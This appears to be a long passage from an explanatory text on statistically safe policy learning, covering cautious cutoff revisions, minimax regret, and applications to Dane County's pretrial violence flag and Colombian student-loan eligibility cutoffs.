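*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a guarantee with no slack when each person's probability of having received treatment is known. The guarantee does not depend on the complexity of a policy class. However, it limits the chance of individual harm instead of average harm, and it requires overlap, so it cannot replace the theorem for an agency with a fixed cutoff.

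The supplemental appendix reports simulations of the empirical safe policy with 500 to 2,000 records, three confidence levels and three limits on how fast outcomes can change. The policy improved on the status quo on average in every combination. It could still have done worse in many individual simulations, and the simulated outcomes were smoother than the method assumed.

The general theorem shows that the method becomes safe as records accumulate, but with only 1,891 records the theorem cannot support a promise of a 95 per cent chance of no material harm. An agency that wants to make that promise to the public should therefore do a calculation for its own list of rules.

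### When the assumptions are wrong

More data reduces sampling error, but it can also make a false assumption more harmful. Suppose the agency assumes that success changes by at most 0.15 per point, when it falls by 0.25 between scores 4 and 3. The true rate at score 3 is then 0.45, and serving an applicant there loses 0.05. With 250 records per score, the band is wide enough to offset the error in the assumed limit. The smallest gain is 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03, so the agency keeps its cutoff and avoids the loss. With 4,000 per score, the band narrows to about ±0.02 and the smallest gain becomes 0.03, so the agency lowers its cutoff and incurs the loss.

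#### Estimating the limit from the same records

The theorem treats the outcome model class as fixed in advance, but Ben-Michael and colleagues set the limit from the data, at a multiple of the largest difference between neighbouring estimates. With 250 records per score, the difference of 0.02 between scores 4 and 5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true difference could easily be 0.08. Even three times the estimate would then be too low. Noise can also make the limit too high, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to overstate the largest true difference. This makes the method more cautious on average, but the limit can still be too low in any one sample.

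Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, show that an analyst who wants a confidence interval for a quantity such as the height of a curve at one point has to choose the smoothness limit in advance. A method that estimates the limit from the data must either gain very little or fail to cover the truth for some curves the analyst considers possible. When the limit is on the curve's rate of change, the one-sided interval that is best in the worst case is already 95.2 per cent as efficient, in large samples, as one designed for a perfectly flat curve, so estimating the limit risks the guarantee for almost no benefit. In the paper's simulations, popular methods that use the data to choose how much to smooth covered the truth much less often than they should have.

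*Adaptive Confidence Bands* describes a similar obstacle for bands around a whole curve, and proposes a weaker kind of coverage that concerns the curve's main features. Armstrong and Kolesár mention adding assumptions about shape as another option. The first approach gives the agency a narrower range with a weaker guarantee, and the second gives it a narrower range that depends on more assumptions.

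#### Trying several specifications

The limit is one of many choices Ben-Michael and colleagues have to make, along with the confidence level, policy class and utility function. They examine how their results vary with these choices, but leave a formal treatment of such checks to future work.

Suppose an agency tries limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 per point, and adopts a new cutoff if it shows a gain under any of them. A gain is easiest to show under 0.05, so the agency is in effect assuming that limit. Dividing α by three would not help, because α does not account for the risk that an assumed limit is false. If the agency instead requires a gain under all three limits, it is protected as long as at least one of them is true.

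Searching over different outcomes or samples also creates a multiple-testing problem. If an agency tries five definitions of employment, each with a 5 per cent risk of error, and reports the most favourable result, the risk of error can be as high as 25 per cent.

#### A different population or a different utility

The theorem also assumes that the records are a random sample of the people whom the new rule will govern. Even if every success rate stays the same, a change in the mix of applicants can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a lower cutoff gains 0.10 for each applicant who scores 3 and loses 0.05 for each who scores 2. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 0.025 per person affected. If applicants who score 2 become three times as common as those who score 3, the average becomes a loss of 0.0125. A rule with a positive worst case at every score it changes is not vulnerable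 to a change in the mix, but the theorem does not protect an agency if the success rates themselves change.

People who value outcomes differently can also disagree about whether a change is safe. With a band of ±0.08 and a limit of 0.05 per point, at least 57 per cent of applicants who score 3 would succeed with training, compared with a recorded 40 per cent without it. Even in the worst case, training them is a net gain for anyone who thinks a training place costs less than 0.17. The agency can report this range of costs with its decision, so that people can check whether the guarantee holds for the cost they have in mind.

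### Repeated revisions

An agency that revises its rule every year risks making things worse each time. If each of ten revisions has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad revision is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Limiting each revision to a 0.5 per cent chance of error keeps the overall chance at or below 5 per cent, but makes each improvement harder to adopt.

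Small permitted losses can also add up without any statistical error. If each new rule may fall 0.01 below the previous one, ten revisions can leave the agency 0.10 below where it started, even if each stays within its margin. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the problem for diagnostic software. The software's accuracy is measured by how often it detects a disease and how often it clears a healthy patient. A manufacturer submits a series of updates, each 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure gets worse. One approval policy compares each update with the latest approved version, at a 5 per cent error rate and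 with a tolerance of 5 points. Under this policy, both measures were significantly worse at the end of the simulation than at the start.

Comparing each update only with the original version does not solve the problem, because the manufacturer can still lose all later improvements. In a simulation where the quality of updates rose and fell, this policy performed about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues instead compare each update with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. This prevented the gradual decline but slowed progress when updates were good. With improvements of 4 points at a time, one version of their method produced final software that was on average about 4 points less accurate than under the simpler policy.

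They conclude that their own policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the possible improvement. One solution they suggest is a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. Their error control also relies on the ranking of versions staying fairly constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

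Moving the cutoff in small steps has one advantage over making a single large change. Once the agency serves applicants who score 3, it can observe their success rate with training, which it previously had to extrapolate. If that rate is clearly below 0.50, the agency can restore the old cutoff before it considers applicants who score 2.

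## What gains does caution give up?

Suppose again that success can change by up to 0.25 per point of score, so that serving applicants who score 3 yields a gain between −0.05 and 0.45 per person affected. Under maximin gain, the agency keeps its cutoff at 4, which avoids a possible loss of 0.05 per person but may forgo a gain nine times as large. These applicants are a fifth of the total, so across all applicants the agency avoids a loss of at most 0.01 and may give up a gain of up to 0.09. More records of the same kind would not change either figure.

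### How far the cautious rule can fall behind

Ben-Michael and colleagues call the regret of the cautious rule its optimality gap, V(π⋆) − V(π̂). They limit it by the width of the model class, which measures how much the possible outcome functions disagree about the decisions that a policy would change. For a policy π and an outcome function m, let

D(π, m) = E[ Σₐ π(X, a) {1 − π₀(X, a)} m(a, X) ]

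D counts outcomes only where the new policy differs from the status quo. The width W(π) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of D over all functions in M.

With unlimited data, if the truth is in M and a good outcome is worth the same amount u under every action, then

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ u × W(π⋆)

The proof in the supplemental appendix is short:

1. The true value of π̂ is at least its worst-case value, so the gap is at most V(π⋆) minus the worst-case value of π̂.
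2. No policy in the class has a better worst case than π̂, so the gap is also at most V(π⋆) minus the worst-case value of π⋆ itself.
3. The true value of π⋆ and its worst-case value both lie in its identified set, and the length of that set is u × W(π⋆).

If the oracle serves score 3, the success rate there could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, so the width is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. The agency's regret can reach only 0.09. The bound is 0.01 higher because step 2 doesn't account for the status quo being worth 0.01 more than the worst case of serving score 3. If the status quo is the oracle, the width is zero and caution gives up nothing.

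With a finite sample, the agency uses the enlarged class M̂ instead. The second theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α − δ,

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ 2C Ŵ(π⋆) + 6C(K − 1) [ maxₐ Rₙ(Πₐ) + 2√( log((K − 1)/δ) / n ) ]

Ŵ is the width of M̂, averaged over the records. The other term is the slack from the safety theorem, which shrinks as records accumulate if the policy class is simple enough. The width need not shrink. With 250 records per score and a band of ±0.08, the success rate at score 3 could be anywhere from 0.37 to 1, which gives a width of 0.126. With 4,000 per score the width is about 0.108, and with unlimited data it is still 0.10. (The proof has u where the theorem has 2C. For the agency u is 1 and 2C is 2, so it can halve the first term.)

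The appendix's simulations show the same pattern. Average regret fell as the sample grew, and it was lower with a lower confidence level or a stricter limit on how fast outcomes change, but it did not fall to zero.

An agency therefore has to give up some potential gains to make the guarantee stronger. A higher confidence level widens the band, and a larger outcome model class is more likely to contain the truth but leaves more functions to guard against. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare this to the trade-off in hypothesis testing between a low rate of false positives and a high chance of detecting a real effect.

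### The size of the model class

The agency cannot calculate Ŵ(π⋆), because it does not know which policy is the oracle. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest calculating the width for every policy in the class and reporting the largest, which they call the size of the model class.

Suppose the agency considers every possible cutoff, has unlimited data, and applies the limit of 0.25 per point both with and without training. Serving everyone is the policy that goes furthest beyond what the data show. The success rate with training could be 0.45 to 0.95 at score 3, 0.20 to 1 at score 2, and 0 to 1 at score 1. The size of the uncertainty is therefore 0.2 × (0.50 + 0.80 + 1.00) = 0.46. It would be 0.60 without the limit, so the limit removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty at these scores.

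A size of 0.46 suggests that the agency may not know enough to improve its rule, but does not prove it. The oracle may be close to the status quo, in which case there is little to gain however wide the ranges are elsewhere. A wide range can also lie entirely above zero. If a training place cost nothing, the same success rates at score 3 would imply a gain of 0.05 to 0.55. The range would still be 0.50 wide, but the agency would serve the new group.

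A small size can mislead too. An agency that considers only cutoffs of 3 and 4 has a size of 0.10, but the corresponding oracle is also limited to those two. If the best cutoff is 1, the size does not include what the agency loses by leaving it out.

### What a 5 per cent test implies

Even when the data identify the effect, an agency that demands statistical significance will sometimes reject a good rule because the estimate is too noisy. A 5 per cent test implicitly gives harm about 102 times the weight of an equal missed gain. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, derives such weights by comparing two expected losses.

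The planner knows the results of the status quo and has a noisy estimate of the innovation's gain. It adopts the innovation if the estimate exceeds some number of standard errors, t. If the innovation is harmful, the expected loss is the size of the harm times the probability of adopting it. If the innovation is beneficial, the expected loss is the size of the benefit times the probability of rejecting it. Opocher gives the largest value of each for normally distributed estimates. Measured in standard errors, they are

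largest expected harm = max over h ≥ 0 of h × Φ(−h − t)

largest expected gain forgone = max over h ≥ 0 of h × Φ(t − h)

where h is the size of the true effect in standard errors. Tiny effects cost little even when the planner gets them wrong, and very large effects are hard to get wrong, so both losses peak in between.

A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level adopts an innovation only if its estimated gain over the status quo exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The expected harm is largest when the innovation is truly 0.41 standard errors worse than the status quo. The test then adopts it in about 2 per cent of samples, for an expected loss of 0.008 standard errors. The expected gain forgone is largest when the innovation is truly 1.46 standard errors better. The test then fails to adopt it in about 57 per cent of samples, for an expected loss of 0.84 standard errors.

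Tetenov's planner multiplies the harm by a weight K and chooses the threshold that minimises the larger of the weighted harm and the gain forgone. Raising the threshold reduces the harm but increases the gain forgone, so the best threshold makes the two losses equal. The 5 per cent test is best only if K is about 102, which is the gain forgone (0.84) divided by the unweighted harm (0.008), calculated before rounding.

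| Test level | Threshold t | Largest expected harm | Largest expected gain forgone | Implied weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (adopt if the estimate is positive) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 34% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.008 | 0.84 | 102 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.0013 | 1.26 | 970 |

If the estimated effect on employment has a standard error of 4 percentage points, the 5 per cent test limits the expected harm to 0.03 points but may forgo an expected gain of 3.3 points.

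A more familiar calculation gives a weight of 19 instead of 102 by treating every harmful adoption as 19 times as bad as a missed improvement, whatever their size. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, explains that the weight must be much larger when losses depend on the size of the error, because mistakes about effects near zero then hardly matter. He considers whether loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, could justify conventional tests. A loss-aversion factor of 3 would justify only a test at the 34 per cent significance level.

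Caution can give up a lot when the possible gain is much bigger than the possible harm. In an example from *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, a new treatment might lengthen average life by four years or shorten it by two-thirds of a year. A conventional trial has a 20 per cent chance of missing the improvement and a 5 per cent chance of adopting the inferior treatment, so its largest expected loss is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates reduces it to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 years.

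Minimax regret is sometimes more cautious than a hypothesis test. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares the two in an application about providing information. In most cases where they disagreed, the test withheld the information and minimax regret provided it. But in 18 subgroups, minimax regret withheld information that a test at the 5 or 10 per cent level would have provided, often because one arm of the trial was much larger than the other.

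Partial identification makes the imbalance worse. In the earlier example of a country deciding whether to adopt a policy tried elsewhere, the cautious rule had an expected harm of at most 0.03 and an expected regret of up to 36, a ratio of more than 1,000. Tetenov's ratio for a given test stays the same as the sample grows, because both losses shrink with the standard error, but in the country's case only the harm shrinks towards zero.

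### When the status quo is bad

One objection to caution is that a rule should not be protected merely because it came first. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that maximin gain has a "strong bias toward the status quo", and they stress that a lack of strong evidence for change does not make the present rule desirable.

A neighbouring district shows how arbitrary the result can be. Its agency trains everyone who scores 3 or more, and 64 per cent of those who score 3 find work. After the cost of a training place, serving them is worth 0.54 per person. Suppose that 38 per cent of its untrained applicants who score 2 find work. If the success rate without training can change by at most 0.25 per point of score, between 13 and 63 per cent of those who score 3 would find work without training. Ending their training could therefore lose 0.41 or gain 0.09 per person, so the cautious choice is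 to continue. The first agency doesn't train applicants who score 3 and the second does, yet both can call their rule the safe one. If the applicants are alike, at least one agency forgoes a gain, unless training makes exactly no difference to their value.

One argument for caution is that some changes are hard to reverse. An agency that wrongly keeps its rule can still adopt the better one next year, but an agency that has closed a training centre may not be able to reopen it. A cutoff, however, is easy to move back, and only lowering it produces the data that would reveal a mistake. Manski, in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, considers a planner who chooses treatments for a new cohort in each period, starting with no knowledge of the innovation. In that setting, an early choice need not bind later cohorts. Waiting also gives up gains, because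 the people who pass through in the meantime usually lose the benefit for good.

Accountability is another reason for caution. Officials have to answer for harm that follows a change they made, and a demanding standard makes it harder for them to pass off a policy they favour as an improvement. This is a good argument for announcing a standard in advance and keeping to it, but a weaker one for any particular standard, since an agency can commit to a 34 per cent test as firmly as to a 5 per cent one.

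An agency also owes evidence to the people affected. Someone who would lose a training place can reasonably ask for strong evidence that the loss serves a purpose. This argument is weaker when the agency is only offering something new that people can refuse. It also applies to the present rule. An applicant who scores 3 can ask what evidence supports turning her away, and the agency has never tried the alternative.

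Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, defends strict tests on the grounds that they deter people from proposing innovations they know to be worthless. Suppose a company knows that its drug is worthless, a trial costs c, and approval would bring a profit of b. If a worthless drug passes with probability α, the company expects to lose money on the trial whenever αb is less than c. A regulator can therefore deter such trials by setting α just below c/b. For a representative drug, Tetenov puts the cost of final-stage trials at $119 million and the profit at roughly $802 million, which gives a test level of 14.9 per cent. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level would be 2.7 per cent.

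This argument could apply to a court whose supplier wants to sell it a new risk score. It is much weaker for an agency that is searching its own records for a better cutoff and doesn't profit from finding one.

These replies can justify giving harm more weight than an equal missed gain, perhaps several times more. In the score example, an agency that cannot use a lottery would keep its cutoff under weighted minimax regret only if it weighted harm at least nine times as heavily as missed gain, which some agencies might defend. Maximin gain keeps the cutoff no matter how large the possible gain is, and none of the replies supports doing that as a general rule.

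### Lowering the price

The simplest way to be less cautious is to accept a lower confidence level. With 250 records per score, reducing the confidence level from 95 to 80 per cent narrows the band from ±0.08 to about ±0.065. The agency can then serve score 3 if success changes by at most 0.135 per point, up from 0.12. Even ignoring sampling error would raise the limit only to 0.20. A lower confidence level therefore doesn't help an agency that believes success could change by 0.25 per point, because its problem is missing data rather than sampling error.

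Considering only small changes to the rule shrinks the model class, as the fall from 0.46 to 0.10 showed. According to the appendix, the cautious rule is close to optimal under a Lipschitz restriction if most people are near the boundary between the old decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues accept that a more flexible policy class might contain better rules, but think an agency is unlikely to achieve those gains. However, a narrow class doesn't strengthen the evidence at score 3, so with a limit of 0.25 per point, the agency would still reject even the smallest reduction in its cutoff.

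Better-supported assumptions can change that decision. If the agency could justify a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the worst case at score 3 would rise from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.05. The justification might come from a district with a lower cutoff, or from a trial that lets the agency restrict effects instead of outcomes. But an agency that tightens the limit only because the looser one blocks a change has no guarantee.

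The remaining option is to collect the missing data by randomising near the boundary. Suppose the agency offers 100 training places by lottery to applicants who score 3. If training is as harmful as the assumptions allow, the lottery loses the equivalent of 100 × 0.05 = 5 jobs. If the true success rate with training is 0.70, a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the gain will be above zero in more than 99 per cent of such lotteries. With 1,000 such applicants a year, training them all at that success rate would gain the equivalent of 200 jobs a year. If the true gain is close to zero, 100 places will not show whether training helps, but choosing wrongly would then lose few jobs.

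Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the trade-off between safety and optimality disappears when the baseline policy is random and gives every action some chance. The width then shrinks as records accumulate. They advise against using their own method there, because methods that use the known probabilities need weaker assumptions and make better use of the data. A lottery confined to score 3 removes the trade-off only for that score, and a court may be unable to hold one.

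After a first trial, an agency can ask whether a second is worth the money. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, allow three choices: adopt the policy, keep the status quo, or pay for a follow-up study and decide afterwards. Under minimax regret, the agency adopts the policy if the estimate is sufficiently positive, keeps the status quo if it is sufficiently negative, and pays for more data in between. The abstention value, or A-value, is the follow-up cost at which the agency is indifferent between deciding now and running the study. It is higher when the evidence is less conclusive. For a given p-value, it is also higher when the estimate is less precise, because the effects still in doubt are larger.

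Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculate A-values for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up as precise as the original study. The median is about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so more data would be worth little for most programmes and a great deal for a few. If a follow-up costs $500,000, it would be worthwhile for only three programmes. These figures leave out the benefits people forgo during the study, so they suit policies that will last much longer than the delay.

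## What has the method found in real rules?

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their method to find out whether Dane County, Wisconsin, could safely improve the formulas that advise its judges on bail. They found support for changing one part of the system, a flag for violent crime, and learned little about the rest.

### The assessment and the trial

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a short hearing to set the terms of release. The judge can accept a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment rates three risks for the period before trial. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it flags arrestees with a raised risk of a new violent crime. The formulas use age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The flag appears at 4 points or more, counted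 as follows:

| Risk factor | Points towards the flag |
|---|---|
| Current offence is violent, arrestee over 20 | 2 |
| Current offence is violent, arrestee 20 or younger | 3 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. It recommends cash bail and the strictest supervision for anyone with a flag, a serious violent charge or an extradition. For everyone else, it looks up the two scores in a matrix, which recommends a signature bond if both are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. Judges can ignore the recommendation, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) confirms that their decisions did not always match it.

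The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse only first arrests, so that one case would not affect another. The judge received the assessment in 948 of these 1,891 cases.

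The county wanted to know whether to use the assessment at all, so it randomised whether the judge saw it. Randomising the scores would have meant giving judges ratings that the formula did not support when they were deciding on people's liberty. At 4 points, the trial therefore shows how a flagged assessment compares with no assessment, but not how an unflagged assessment would have worked.

Showing judges the assessment changed their decisions more than it changed outcomes. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the results of the whole trial. Among arrestees with a new-crime score of 5, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the judge saw the assessment. But showing the assessment had no significant effect on missed court dates, new crimes, new violent crimes, days in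 jail or racial fairness. They suggest that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk arrestees poorly, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrestees. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, had already announced that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

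### Raising the cutoff for the violence flag

Ben-Michael and colleagues first keep the points as they are and ask whether 4 is the right cutoff. They set the cost of a flag at 1, to represent the burden of any extra detention on the arrestee, the community and the public budget. A new violent crime costs u, and they try values of u from 1 to 20 because they do not think researchers should choose it. Removing a flag from one person therefore gains

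1 − u × (increase in that person's probability of a new violent crime)

If u is 7, removing the flag is worthwhile as long as this probability rises by less than 1/7, or about 14 percentage points.

The policy class contains eight cutoffs, from 0 to 7. An 80 per cent confidence band covers the estimated effects at all seven point totals from 0 to 6. The limit on how much effects can change per point is again C times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates.

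For any u up to 7, the cautious rule raises the cutoff to at least 6, even at C = 10, the loosest limit tested. With a cutoff of 6, only arrestees with the highest total in the data are still flagged, so the number of flags falls by 95 per cent. At higher values of u, the result depends more on C. At C = 3, for example, the cutoff returns to 4 once u reaches 13.

Such a large change can pass because flags seem to have prevented little violence. For arrestees with 4 points or fewer, showing judges the assessment hardly affected bail decisions or violent crime. At 5 points, judges who saw it required cash bail over 30 percentage points more often, but violent crime did not fall meaningfully. It fell only at 6 points, which very few arrestees have.

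The method had almost no chance of recommending more flags, because the limit for flagging allows practically any effect below 4 points. The data could therefore support a more lenient cutoff but not a stricter one.

### How far to trust the lower number of flags

The result depends heavily on u. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson in which half the respondents considered being assaulted as bad as five days to six months in detention. That gives an assault a weight between 1/6 and 6 relative to a month in detention, and any weight in that range supports a change. But a flag is not equivalent to a month in detention, and if one flag in ten led to an extra month, the same answers would put u between about 1.7 and 60. Much of that range supports the existing cutoff. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a larger benchmark may be more appropriate.

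The result at C = 10 also depends on what happened to people with 5 points. The effect of an unflagged assessment can then change by 0.16 per point. Someone with 5 points is two points away from the nearest unflagged arrestees, so the limit allows violent crime to be 32 percentage points higher without the flag than the data at 3 points suggest. With u at 7, removing the flag is acceptable only if it raises violent crime by no more than 14 percentage points. By the published formula, the method can therefore remove the flag only if the recorded effect of the flagged assessment at 5 points was at least 18 percentage points worse than that of the unflagged one at 3 points. That estimate is presumably very noisy, since the supplemental appendix describes the change in violent crime at 5 points as not meaningful. The method applies its confidence band only to the effects it extrapolates and makes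 no allowance for error in the recorded ones. A chance excess of violent crime among flagged arrestees would therefore make removing their flags look safer than it is.

The 80 per cent refers to this band. The general safety theorem adds little protection because, with u at 7 and 1,891 cases, it allows a loss of about 5.6 per arrestee, over five times the loss from flagging everyone.

One official's habits may explain part of the small effect. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, interviewed Jason Hanson, the court commissioner who conducted the great majority of the hearings. He said he paid little attention to the flag because he doubted that it distinguished arrestees well. He looked mainly at the other two scores and the arrestee's record, which were on the same sheet. The extra cash bail at 5 points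 may therefore reflect the rest of the sheet rather than the flag. Hanson also thought he had become better at guessing parts of the assessment when he did not receive it, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. Removing flags could have a larger effect under a judge who takes them seriously.

His comments also raise doubts about how much harm a flag does. A flag that the judge ignores does the arrestee no harm, so removing it brings no benefit. In another analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues count the harm as coming from the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of from the flag. They then have to extrapolate the judge's decisions as well as the arrestees' behaviour, and guard against the worst case for both. Here they let the points for each risk factor change, and find no safe improvement at any confidence level above zero. The case for fewer flags therefore depends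 on treating the flag itself as harmful.

### Changing the points

Ben-Michael and colleagues also keep the cutoff at 4 but allow any whole number of points for each risk factor, assuming that the factors' effects are additive. At 80 per cent confidence, the cautious rule flags nobody when u is 1, because preventing a violent crime then counts for no more than the harm of a flag. As u rises, the rule moves towards the original and matches it from u = 14. Between those values, it gives fewer points than the original for a violent current offence and for earlier violent convictions. At every confidence level above zero, it flags only people whom the original rule also flagged.

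This analysis supports the same direction of change without limiting how fast effects can vary with the point total. However, it assumes that the factors' effects add up, and a test found some evidence that factors interact for flagged arrestees. If the model allows pairs of factors to interact, the cautious rule keeps the status quo at any reasonable confidence level once u exceeds 1. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore caution against over-interpreting the new points. Using more of the assessment's risk factors adds uncertainty, which returns the rule to the status quo at a lower u.

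### The parts that could not be improved

The size of the model class, which measures how much the possible outcome functions disagree, is at or near its maximum for both the missed-court-date score and the new-crime score. With any allowance for sampling error, the cautious rule leaves both scores unchanged when the bad outcome has a weight above 2. Merging each score's six levels into "low" and "high" makes the model class much smaller, but the estimates are still too noisy to support a change.

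The bail matrix applied to 1,544 of the cases, because cash bail was automatically recommended in the others. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider only matrices that never become more lenient as either score rises, and they again assume additive effects. They can learn almost nothing about the seven detailed risk levels, because some levels occur with only one new-crime score.

The choice between a signature bond and cash bail is more promising. Under additivity, the data identify the effect of recommending cash bail for arrestees who score 2 to 4 for missed court dates and 3 or 4 for new crimes. The current recommendation for all of them is a signature bond, so the estimate comes from people who share one of their scores. But people with a new-crime score of 3 are recommended for cash bail only if they score 5 or 6 for missed court dates, and there are only three such cases. If the analysts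 ignore sampling error and give violent crime a high enough weight, the method recommends cash bail for all of these arrestees. If they allow for even a small amount of sampling error, it keeps the existing matrix.

Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for change does not justify the existing rule. Danser and colleagues give a specific reason to heed this warning. They found that arrestees with different scores for the risk of missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. A score that predicts poorly may well deserve replacement, even if these data are not enough to identify a safe alternative.

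### Using differences between cutoffs

Everyone in Dane County faced the same formula. Where regions have different cutoffs, Zhang and colleagues use outcomes from another region, as in the earlier example of two training districts.

Suppose region g has a cutoff of c and region h has a lower one. Let m(x, g) be the average outcome of eligible applicants from region g with score x. No one in region g is eligible below c, so m(x, g) is unknown there, but region h reveals m(x, h). The missing average is

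m(x, g) = m(x, h) + d(x)

where d(x) is the difference between the regions. At scores of c and above, applicants in both regions are eligible, so the records reveal this difference. Zhang and colleagues take its value at the cutoff, d(c), and assume that it changes by at most λ per point below that. The worst case for making someone with score x eligible in region g is then

m(x, h) + d(c) − λ(c − x)

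To judge a higher cutoff, the method works in the other direction and borrows the outcomes of ineligible applicants from a stricter region.

If λ is zero, the difference is constant, which is the "parallel trends" assumption used in studies that compare places before and after a reform. The method also needs the different regions to have applicants with the same scores.

When several regions could serve as the comparison, the main method uses the one with the nearest suitable cutoff. Combining the limits from all of them would give a narrower range, but Zhang and colleagues leave choosing a policy from that range to future work.

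### New cutoffs for Colombian student loans

ACCES, the Colombian loan programme for low-income students, decides eligibility by rank in the national school-leaving exam, where 1 is the best rank and 1,000 the worst. Until 2008 the cutoff was 850 nationwide, but by 2010 each department had its own. Zhang and colleagues analyse 11,635 applicants from 23 departments in 2010. The cutoffs ranged from 559 in the Capital District, the strictest, to 828 in Magdalena. The outcome is whether the applicant enrolled in any form of higher education.

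In the comparison between Antioquia and the Capital District, for example, the difference in enrolment is assumed to change by at most about 0.18 percentage points per rank. An applicant ranked 600 is 41 ranks outside the Capital District's cutoff, so the assumption allows a change of about 7 percentage points in either direction.

The table shows the results at M = 1, which means that the limits equal the rates of change estimated from the data.

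| Policy | Worst-case enrolment rate | Change in enrolments | Eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 79.44% | 0 | 8,971 |
| New cutoff for each department | 80.14% | +82 | 9,260 |
| New cutoffs, no increase in eligibility | 79.74% | +34 | 8,971 |
| New cutoffs, departments keep their order | 80.01% | +67 | 9,300 |
| Best single national cutoff | 79.05% | −45 | 9,607 |

The utility counts enrolments but not the cost of loans, so part of the gain in the second row comes from making 289 more applicants eligible. The third row is a better test of whether the cutoffs are in the right places, because its rule only moves eligibility between departments.

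The last row shows why the policy class has to include the status quo. A single cutoff cannot reproduce the existing differences between departments, so the guarantee does not apply. The best single cutoff, 779, makes more applicants eligible than any other policy in the table, but its worst case is worse than the status quo.

#### Noise in the worst case

These figures are less cautious than they look because Zhang and colleagues calculate each worst case from point estimates, without a confidence band. This is equivalent to setting the confidence level to zero in the Dane County analysis, where the method then changed several parts of the assessment that it left alone at higher levels. Zhang and colleagues prove that any loss shrinks as records accumulate, but their theorem does not give a probability of harm for this sample.

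The capacity-neutral policy moves eligibility for only 49 places, so a gain of 34 enrolments would be about 0.7 per place moved, which is a lot for a worst case. Cauca receives the largest increase, yet the estimated effect of eligibility at its cutoff is −0.02 with a standard error of 0.86. The effect at the cutoff is significant at the 5 per cent level in only three of the 23 departments. Searching up to 270 cutoffs in each department favours cutoffs whose estimates happen to be too high, so at least some of the gain is probably noise.

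Zhang and colleagues also simulated two regions based on the programme, with 1,000 to 16,000 records. When the existing cutoffs were already the best, the new ones caused a loss that shrank towards zero as the sample grew. Otherwise, the method improved on the existing cutoffs on average at every sample size.

The estimated gain falls gradually as M, which multiplies all the limits, rises from 0 to 4. But for some pairs of departments, raising M barely relaxes the assumption. The smallest of the 506 limits is about 0.000004 per rank, so even at M = 4 the difference between that pair of departments could change by less than half a percentage point over the whole range of cutoffs. The largest limit is 0.13 per rank, which allows almost any difference after eight ranks.

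The guarantee also covers only the average across all departments. The capacity-neutral policy reduces eligibility in eleven of them, with the largest cuts in Huila, Sucre and Putumayo. In 2010 higher-education coverage was 26 per cent or less in these three departments, compared with about half in Santander and Quindío, where the policy increases eligibility. Zhang and colleagues suggest that loans may lead to more enrolments where there are more places to study, but eligibility rises most in Cauca, where coverage is also low.

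### Why several cutoffs provide more information

In Colombia, some applicants at every rank between 559 and 828 were eligible and others were not. The analyst therefore had outcomes for both actions at the same score and had to extrapolate only the difference between departments. In Dane County, everyone with 4 points had a flag and no one with 3 points did, so the analyst had to extrapolate the effect itself. The Colombian sample was also six times as large, although only 1,958 of its applicants were in the range where eligibility could change.

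The number of possible actions matters too. The loan programme and the violence flag each have two, while the other two scores in Dane County have six levels each and the matrix has seven. Ben-Michael and colleagues expect their approach to work best when a rule has several inputs and each input leaves a large region where more than one action occurs. They mention school enrolment, loans and income limits for social programmes, where different groups often have different thresholds for the same score.

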